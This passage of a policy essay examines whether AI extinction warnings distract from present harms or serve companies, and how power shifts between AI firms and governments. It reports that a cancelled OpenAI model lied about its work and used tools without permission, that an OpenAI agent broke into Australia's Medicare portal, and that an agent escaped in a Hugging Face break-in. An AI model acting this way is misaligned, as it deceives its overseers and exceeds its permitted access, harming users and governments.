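The committees that advise state governments have paid existential risk even less attention. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed all 18 reports that these committees had published. Discrimination came up in 61% of the reports. None discussed AI pursuing goals of its own that conflict with human ones, although 48% of the academic papers used for comparison did.

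The reports gave more space to AI's benefits than to its risks. For government services, they scored 83% of the maximum for discussing benefits and 58% for risks. For agriculture, they mentioned no risks. New Jersey's committee drew on 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry and three from civic groups. In these committees, enthusiasm for AI drew much more attention away from present harms than fear of extinction did.

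Congress paid little attention to harm of any kind. ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 AI-related enactments from January 2020 to March 2025, most of them parts of annual defence acts. (AGORA is an archive of AI laws and policies.) They mainly ordered studies, funded research and brought officials together with companies, and few placed concrete requirements on AI systems. By mid-2025, the race with China had become Congress's main concern about AI, according to R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025*.

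Some evidence, however, suggests that AI governance neglects several present harms. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 laws, company policies and declarations on how well they dealt with 29 kinds of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for rules with enforcement. The average was 0.64, and economic and societal risks were almost entirely unaddressed. The paper included documents chosen partly for their relevance to frontier AI, so it was likely to find less about job loss.

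A broader sample gives a more mixed picture. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* used a language model to classify more than 1,000 AI governance documents, most of them American. Security, reliability, privacy and transparency were among the most covered risks, while concentration of power, environmental damage and the devaluation of human work were among the least covered. Privacy is a present harm, so timing alone doesn't explain which risks are neglected. The neglected risks are economic and social problems that a developer can't fix by improving a model, and governments might have neglected them even if nobody had warned of extinction.

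The best example of existential risk crowding out present harms is the 2023 Bletchley summit. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the other dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming rather than local air pollution. That is a reasonable defence of one meeting, but a summit also brings publicity and ministers' time, and Bletchley gave less of both to present harms.

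This didn't last long. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) follows the change through the next two summits. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies made safety commitments, but the hosts added innovation to the agenda. At Paris in early 2025, US vice-president JD Vance said he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists the Paris summit's five workstreams as public goods, the labour market, culture, global governance, and trust, safety and security combined. Within 15 months, a present concern, the labour market, had its own workstream while extinction had none, though growth and competition had gained more attention than either.

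Arvind Narayanan co-wrote an essay in 2023 questioning whether extinction was an urgent priority. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out in April 2025, he wrote that he had been wrong to worry that talk of extinction would distract from present harms, and that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He considered the effect on individual opinions separately from the effect on the coalitions that lobby governments, and thought the evidence did not support the worry in either case. He argued that since Biden's order, the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

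### What would settle the claim about institutions?

Most of the evidence on money and policy shows that work on present harms continued after 2023. This refutes the claim that talk of extinction took over the agenda, but not the weaker claim that governments and donors would have done more about present harms if they had heard less about extinction. To test the weaker claim, researchers would need to find out what particular institutions gave up to focus on extinction.

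Budgets and staff lists would be the most direct evidence. A regulator with 50 people working on discrimination might set up a team of ten to examine frontier models. Transferring all ten from the discrimination team would cut that team by a fifth, while hiring ten new people would leave it intact. Researchers would also need to know why the regulator moved staff, because a budget cut or a change of government could have the same result.

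Records of how laws were made would also help. A committee's calendar shows whether the committee cancelled a hearing on hiring software to make room for one on loss of control over AI. Successive drafts of a bill show whether legislators removed protections for workers as they added rules on catastrophic risk, and interviews might reveal why. The European Union's decision to postpone some of its AI requirements needs the same examination, since a delay can have many causes.

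Researchers could test the distraction hypothesis by comparing state legislatures' work before and after the warnings of September 2026. Most legislatures had finished their sessions by July, so most will hold their first full session since the warnings in 2027. Researchers could count the hearings, bills and new staff each state devotes to present harms, and compare states where legislators took up the warnings with similar states where they did not. A decline in attention to present harms only in the first group would be the best evidence so far for the hypothesis. If attention stayed the same or rose in both groups, critics would have little evidence left to support it.

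## Do warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that give them?

Even if warnings of extinction don't detract from work on present harms, they could still make AI companies more powerful. Critics who suspect this worry about regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In the simplest version of their argument, executives warn of catastrophe because the warnings benefit their companies.

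According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), industries are especially prone to regulatory capture when they innovate fast, know far more than their regulators and concentrate their resources in a few firms. The AI industry meets all three conditions. Lawmakers who realise they don't understand the technology ask people who do, and many of those people work for the companies the law would cover.

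### How a warning could pay

A warning that an AI model might overthrow humanity is first of all an advertisement, because it implies that the model can do routine office work such as invoicing. It also moves scrutiny from what a firm has already done, such as what its chatbot told a teenager, to what a future model might do. It makes the firm's staff indispensable as experts, since nobody else has seen the newest models. And it makes strict licensing look reasonable, which suits companies that can afford the licence.

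Sam Altman gave critics their best example in May 2023, when he asked a US Senate committee for an agency to license the most capable models. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, expressed the critics' suspicion in Earle (2026), *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

How much a licensing law hinders smaller competitors depends on which companies must comply. Suppose a licence costs $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion but half the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million, so the licence would strongly protect the large company from competition. If the law exempts firms with revenue below $500 million, however, the start-up pays nothing, and the smallest firm covered pays 1% of its revenue. Large companies would then have much less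 reason to want the law.

### What to look for

If companies warn mainly for profit, their conduct should differ from that of people who believe what they say.

| Evidence | If the warnings are a strategy | If the warnings are sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Private statements | Calmer than the public ones | At least as worried |
| Costly actions | Rare, and mostly for show | Some real delays and lost sales |
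| Lobbying on actual bills | Support for rules that rivals can't afford | Support for rules that bind the company itself |
| People with no financial stake | Mostly unworried | Many share the worry |

Private statements and the views of outsiders are the best evidence of whether company leaders believe their own warnings. Lobbying is better evidence of what a company wants. Someone can sincerely fear a disaster and still want the rules against it to suit their own firm.

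### Private statements

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman had no AI product to advertise at the time, which is some evidence that he was sincere, although his fear of AI and his rivalry with Google appear within a few sentences of each other.

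Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. In the post that VandeHei and Allen reproduced, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press but express them in private. A marketing campaign would work the other way round. The two journalists had spent months talking with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who sounded more and more frightened. (People who talk to reporters may be unusually worried, and they know that somebody is listening. The 2015 email is better evidence for that reason.)

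OpenAI sounded calmer with European officials. In a 2022 paper, which *Time* published the following June, the company argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. Someone who sincerely feared a future catastrophe could say this about a weak model. But it also fits the capture argument well, since OpenAI was asking for light rules on the product it was selling while its chief executive recommended strict ones for products it hadn't built yet.

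### The California bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophe and let the state sue those that didn't. The bill then needed only the governor's signature, so large AI companies that wanted such rules had a chance to support them.

Most of the companies opposed the bill, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, as did Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI start-ups. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers out of the state. Musk, who by then owned a rival AI company, supported it. Anthropic at first asked for changes, including an end to enforcement before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of them, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits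 probably outweighed its costs, but he did not endorse it. Governor Newsom then vetoed it.

The companies divided again over SB 53, the milder disclosure law of 2025. Anthropic endorsed it, while trade groups representing large technology firms opposed it. OpenAI sent Newsom a letter that did not name the bill but asked California to treat companies as compliant if they followed federal or European rules.

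This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry invented the danger to get itself regulated. That idea could still hold if companies wanted licences, which keep rivals out, but disliked liability and disclosure, which only cost them money. They should then have kept asking for licences, but in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous".

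His reversal is also hard to explain if his warnings were sincere. Someone who thinks his industry might end the world, and who once asked for a licensing agency, needs a good reason to oppose much weaker laws. Conflicting state rules are a reason, but Congress had passed nothing to replace them.

Either account explains Anthropic's conduct more easily. Anthropic had published a safety framework in 2023, so SB 53 required little that it wasn't already doing and made its competitors catch up. Supporting a law that burdened Anthropic more than its rivals would be much better evidence of sincerity. So would accepting enforcement before harm occurs. Anthropic asked legislators to remove such enforcement from SB 1047, although it was the part of the bill that mattered most for an irreversible disaster.

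### Lobbying and elections in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies best known for warnings of catastrophe, spend less on lobbying than Google or Meta. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays figures reported by the *Financial Times*. Their combined spending was less than Google's, which was about $6.5 million. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone.

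The newer companies are catching up quickly, though. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million or so in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. These totals show little about motive, because a company files the same kind of report whether it lobbies for a bill or against it.

Election spending is more informative because donors backed opposing sides. Super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, put $79 million of AI money into 68 congressional races, according to Sataua (2026), *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. Two rival networks drew most of the attention. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. Its largest donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave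 $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife. Public First, which Anthropic supports, wants stronger safeguards.

Their most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. One candidate, the state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

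Some members of Congress suspect that Anthropic is using safety to shut out competitors. The company gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, Public First's advocacy group. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic forbade the use of its money on elections, while Earle reports that the same group gave $3 million to a committee backing Bores. Both reports can be true if the $3 million came from other donors, but a gift that pays for a group's other work frees up money for its campaigns.

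Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to such groups, and treats them as a single effort to buy influence. That overlooks that much of the money was meant to counter the rest. But the Center is right about something more basic. A voter in New York's 12th district heard about AI policy mainly from two sets of people with fortunes invested in AI, and their dispute didn't make either set less powerful.

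The money bought fewer victories than its donors hoped. White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that by the morning after the November election, the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

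On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was also more often dishonest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press on without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

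OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, though a company that warned of catastrophe only for effect would have had good reasons to release it. OpenAI's annual conference for developers was a day away, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra.

Cancelling the launch was a smaller sacrifice than it looks, though. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so it had plenty to sell, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers also don't want an assistant that lies about its work. After the Hugging Face break-in, another escape could have brought lawsuits and bad publicity, so a company that cared only about money might well have made the same decision. The cancellation does show that OpenAI's safety tests can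 stop a launch. If OpenAI long delayed a model that customers loved because its safety staff alone were worried, that would be stronger evidence that it puts safety before profit.

### Warnings before a share sale

The timing of the September 2026 warnings could feed suspicion that they were hype. Campaign Legal Center put the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, and both were moving towards stock market listings. Altman and Amodei joined calls that month for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to a photo caption in The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

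Such warnings might lead an investor to buy more shares because the technology seems very powerful, or they might deter her by suggesting that governments will restrict it, victims will sue and the company may have to shelve its best products. American law gives companies another reason to issue warnings, since those that sell shares to the public must disclose serious risks and can be sued for hiding them. The starkest warnings came from researchers, including one who had just quit.

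Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Economists could do so fairly easily by comparing how the shares of listed AI companies and the rest of the market moved in the hours after each major warning. If AI companies' shares usually rose relative to the market, the advertising theory would have some support.

### People with nothing to sell

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He and Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, publicly supported SB 1047, which Google opposed. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also signed a letter in favour of the bill, including people from OpenAI and Meta, which both opposed it.

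Many less famous researchers share the worry. Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Some of them work for AI companies, and academics have grants and reputations to think about, but it is very hard to believe that so many people are repeating somebody else's sales pitch. Other academics with no more to gain, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, think the danger is exaggerated. Disinterested people therefore disagree about the risk, which rules out the idea that companies made it up.

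### Sincere people can profit too

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how some people support a law for moral reasons while others support it for profit. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they sincerely thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers supported the same laws because they sold alcohol illegally and made more money when the legal shops were closed.

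Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in a 2023 essay, casting the chief executives who asked for regulation as bootleggers. His accusation could itself be lobbying, because his firm invests in start-ups that such rules might hold back. He later gave $25 million to defeat politicians who favoured the rules.

AI also differs from Yandle's example because the Baptist and the bootlegger may be the same person. An executive can be honestly afraid of AI, believe that his company is the most careful one, and conclude that the world is safer if his company leads. He profits from each step, which gives other people good reason to check his reasoning but doesn't mean he is lying.

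Whether companies benefit from these warnings is a separate question from why they give them. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, worries that a field dominated by governments and corporations may make exploitative AI look safe. That could happen even if everyone in the field were sincere. Similarly, when a ministry hires from an AI company because nobody else understands the models, the company gains influence whether or not its warnings were true.

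Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting as a way companies exert influence, and 13 named advocacy. This is expert opinion rather than a count of laws that industry has captured, but it fits the fights in California better than the argument about licences does. On this view, companies talk about danger in general, gain access to policymakers, and use that access to weaken particular bills.

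### Do rules on present harms protect large firms too?

Like warnings of catastrophe, demands to address present harms can serve large companies, which can spread the expense of compliance over more customers. A bias audit, for example, may cost a small maker of hiring software nearly as much as it costs Workday, which has thousands of customers. *Law Proofing the Future* applies its warning about regulatory capture to demands for fairness and privacy as much as to demands for safety.

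Europe's privacy law offers some evidence that regulation can favour large companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied more than 27,000 websites before and after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, by 15%. They mostly kept the big ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. These are short-run figures from one industry, but they come from a law already in force, while the licence that critics of catastrophe warnings fear is still hypothetical.

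Catastrophe laws may give large companies less of an advantage over small ones than discrimination laws do. SB 53 covers only developers of the largest models, which few start-ups can afford to train. A discrimination rule has to cover small firms too, because a biased decision hurts an applicant just as much when the software comes from a company with ten employees. The legislature can lower the cost of complying by paying for audits or publishing a free standard test, but it can't simply exempt all small firms.

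Developers can also gain when rules fall on their customers. According to Schneier on Security, large American companies pleaded with European lawmakers to exempt general-purpose AI from the strictest requirements, which would have left more of the burden on the businesses that use it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one firm that builds a general-purpose system, another that adapts it for a particular use, and a regulator that sets a minimum level of safety for one or both. A weak standard for the second firm alone can make the final product less safe than no standard at all, for instance because the developer leaves the safety work to its customer. Suitable standards for both firms improved safety and performance. The result comes from a mathematical model, but it is a reason to be suspicious when a developer says governments should regulate only the uses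 of AI.

Groups outside the AI industry could benefit too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, universities, health-care providers and media companies, and that any of them could try to capture an AI regulator. For example, a rule that only a licensed lawyer may approve a contract drafted by AI would protect lawyers' income, and might also protect clients from errors.

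Warnings about present harms, such as job losses, can also be advertising. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in several AI cases, argues in his essay *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI companies mainly sell the replacement of workers. When their executives predict mass unemployment, employers hear a promise of lower wage bills. He cites a technology chief executive who dismissed 40% of his staff in early 2026 and credited AI. The company's shares then rose by nearly 25%.

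## How is power shifting between AI companies and governments?

An AI company may gain influence by warning of catastrophe, but it can lose that influence quickly if a government turns against it. In February 2026, the US government tried to cut Anthropic off from all federal agencies and military contractors. That year, AI companies also discovered dangers that governments learned about only when told, in one case about three months after the event. Governments still have more power to punish, but the companies' advantage in information seems to be growing.

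### Four ways to shift power

In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) argue that companies and governments can strengthen as well as weaken each other. Many writers assume instead that one side gains power at the other's expense. Singh and Reuel define power as one side's ability to influence, constrain or enable the other in politics, the economy or technology. Each side can raise or lower the other's power, which gives four modes, and they illustrate each with one case. The last column of the table adds a case from 2026.

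| Mode | Singh and Reuel's case | A case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A government strengthens a company | President Trump repealed Biden's order on AI and promoted Stargate, a venture to invest up to $500 billion in data centres | The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to its AI platform |
| A government weakens a company | The EU can fine large online platforms up to 6% of annual turnover | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain |
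| A company strengthens a government | The Chinese firm DeepSeek censors its models' answers as the law requires, and government services use the models | Anthropic gave US agencies access to its best hacking model |
| A company weakens a government | Russian operatives used Meta's platforms to interfere in the 2016 US election | An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal |

The Meta case is the weakest, because Meta only owned the platforms that the Russians used to interfere. Singh and Reuel admit that it's hard to tell whether a company undermines a government on purpose. They also have no way to measure how much power anyone gains or loses, and they leave out longer-term effects. For example, a government that becomes stronger by using a company's surveillance software may eventually be unable to govern without that company.

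Their framework also treats each government as a single actor, which doesn't fit the events of 2026 very well. One part of the US government tried to cut Anthropic off while other parts began using the company's most powerful model. A federal judge ruled that much of the punishment was illegal.

### What companies have

Companies own most of the compute. The AI Now Institute, a research group very critical of the industry, traces this advantage to about 2012 in its report *Artificial Power* (2025). Around then it became clear that existing algorithms worked much better with more data and processing power. The technology giants already had plenty of both, and they quickly hired the people who could use them. Newer companies still depend on the giants. Microsoft has backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have backed Anthropic.

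The Institute also thinks this power is fragile. It pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had lost $5 billion and that AI companies were seeking subsidies and steady government contracts to reduce their risks. Since then, the estimated values of OpenAI and Anthropic have risen to close to $1 trillion each. This makes a sudden collapse look less likely, though it doesn't prove that they can make a profit.

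Companies have less control over their talent, because engineers can resign or take a rival's side. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Companies also have an advantage because they can study an unreleased model for months before any official hears of it. Even a release may reveal little. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to disclose the model's size, hardware or training data. The most valuable part of this advantage is knowing a model's dangers, because a company that finds one can decide whom to tell first.

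### What governments have

Governments can often influence a company more quickly through procurement than through new laws. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, and a buyer of that size can ask for changes to a supplier's terms. The US government also decides who may export advanced chips to China, so part of a chipmaker's revenue depends on its permission.

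Security classification lets officials decide which companies may do secret work and who may read the findings they classify. Anthropic got its clearance for secret work after 18 months of vetting. The US government can also use the Defense Production Act to compel companies to supply things the government considers essential to national security.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

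The US government used or threatened to use several of these powers against Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, discussed putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses".

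Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest public account of what followed. Lin also let Derek Mobley's case against Workday proceed.

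Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Department held that the law, not a supplier's terms of service, should limit the armed forces. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the Department's partners and other agencies from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later observed that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential to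 national security.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Several agencies blocked Claude within hours. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

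Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic "hostile". The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

#### Two laws, two courts

The Department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Lin heard the first, under a law that defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't see the Department's prompts or change a model after delivering it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned update instead.

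In her final ruling, on 27 August, Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the law allowed. She left the Department free to choose another supplier.

The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., under a 2018 law. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk.

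Both judges in the majority had expressed concern about how unpredictable AI models are. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice.

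People who fear losing control of AI stress that nobody fully understands AI models. The same concern helped a military department exclude Anthropic, which had asked for limits on military use. But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, so unpredictability can't explain why it singled out Anthropic. The government's remaining claim was that it couldn't trust the company.

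The Department has a reasonable case for its underlying demand. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative research group, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that armed forces face too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. This is a good reason to change supplier, but it doesn't explain why a contractor should also have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

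#### Where the dispute stands

The Department can currently keep Claude out of its information systems, including those its contractors work on. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider ban unless a higher court reverses it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse thought the full court would probably grant it, noting that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

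Without waiting for the courts, the Department added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil at the end of August, alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). As of September, it expected to have moved all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

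The Department therefore had bargaining power largely because it could buy from other suppliers, as Hegseth had told Amodei in February. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Department would have had to accept them, build its own models or compel developers to drop them. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 and at least half its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients.

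Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding what the armed forces may do, and many critics of the AI industry would agree. But Anthropic could claim to be defending Americans against surveillance only because it believed the law had a gap. If Congress had set clear limits on AI surveillance, the wording of a contract would have mattered much less.

### Who could use Mythos Preview

While the dispute was in court, Anthropic decided who could use its new model, a decision that governments might have expected to make themselves. On 7 April 2026 it announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it was too good at hacking for general release. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software.

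Anthropic briefed senior US officials before anyone outside the company could use the model, and later gave government partners access. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun using it. The NSA is part of the department that had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk weeks earlier. Lin treated this cooperation as a reason to doubt that the government really feared sabotage.

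The cooperation also suggests that the model gave Anthropic some protection. The government could fairly easily replace Claude as an office assistant or analyst, but no other company was offering the same hacking ability at the time, so officials who needed it had a reason not to ruin the company.

Restricting access to Mythos was probably sensible. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. But the restriction meant that a private company decided whose software got help first. A hospital or small country left out of Project Glasswing had no obvious way to demand to see the criteria or challenge them, as people can when a health ministry rations a scarce vaccine.

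This power didn't last long. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

### The Medicare breach

The Australian government was in a much weaker position than the American one. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

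OpenAI may have needed part of the delay to discover and understand what its agent had done. But for about three months, officials had no reason to inspect the portal or warn anyone whose records might be at risk. Data protection laws typically require whoever holds the data to report a breach. That rule works poorly when the holder doesn't know about the breach and the company whose software caused it may be the only one able to find out.

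The breach weakened the government in Singh and Reuel's sense, whether or not OpenAI meant it to. The delay in telling the government mattered more than the damage, because a government can't investigate, punish or prevent something it hasn't heard about. Once the government knew, it began preparing stricter rules, so a company that delays disclosure may face tighter regulation later.

### The cryptography findings

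While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government in December 2026, well before the public found out. On 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption, designed to resist quantum computers.

Three days later the companies made the discovery public in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They did not name the algorithms or explain their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards.

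Security researchers usually keep this kind of discovery secret until they have warned the people who can repair the flaw, because publishing the method would also help criminals. The public didn't have to rely entirely on the companies' word. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency got its information from the US government, which could therefore decide which allies to brief.

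Secrecy also put investors at a disadvantage, because they had to guess which systems were at risk while the two companies knew. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although the *Financial Times* reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects online payments. Both companies had already decided to move their own systems to the newer standards by the middle of 2027.

Anthropic had handled a related discovery differently on 30 November, when it published four papers on the mathematics behind the newer encryption. Outside cryptographers could read the main attack, and a panel of them concluded that it did not break the American standards. Publication let others correct exaggerated fears within days. Publishing was safer in this case than it would have been for a flaw in encryption that people still depend on.

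### METR's redacted evidence

Outsiders had less evidence for judging METR's November 2026 report that progress at Anthropic had sped up. METR's staff had seen internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

That reason is plausible, because a rival that learned which methods worked could copy them, which would speed up the race that worries people focused on existential risk. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and readers of the public version can't tell which purpose mattered more. METR needs Anthropic's permission both to see the data and to publish its findings.

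Laws on share sales exist mainly to stop companies from misleading investors, but they have also brought out some of the missing information about existential risk. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, the company said it had met that threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

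### Does the choice of risk decide who gets the information?

A government that gives priority to preventing catastrophe has good reasons to work closely with AI companies. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it needs officials cleared to see weapons secrets and engineers who understand the model. Neither group will want to publish the details, so the public has to trust the company and the security agency. The company also gains access to senior officials, and the agency learns early what the model can do.

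Rules on present harms usually need more openness. A regulator can't detect bias in hiring software without records of many decisions, and it relies on rejected applicants to complain. Lawsuits then make some of the evidence public, as Derek Mobley's did with the number of applications rejected through Workday's software.

Mythos Preview and the cryptography findings follow the first pattern closely, but several other cases don't. The Medicare breach concerned the privacy of health data, a classic present harm, yet neither the public nor the government heard about it for months. California's SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk but requires public disclosure. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in may also bring evidence about runaway agents into open court.

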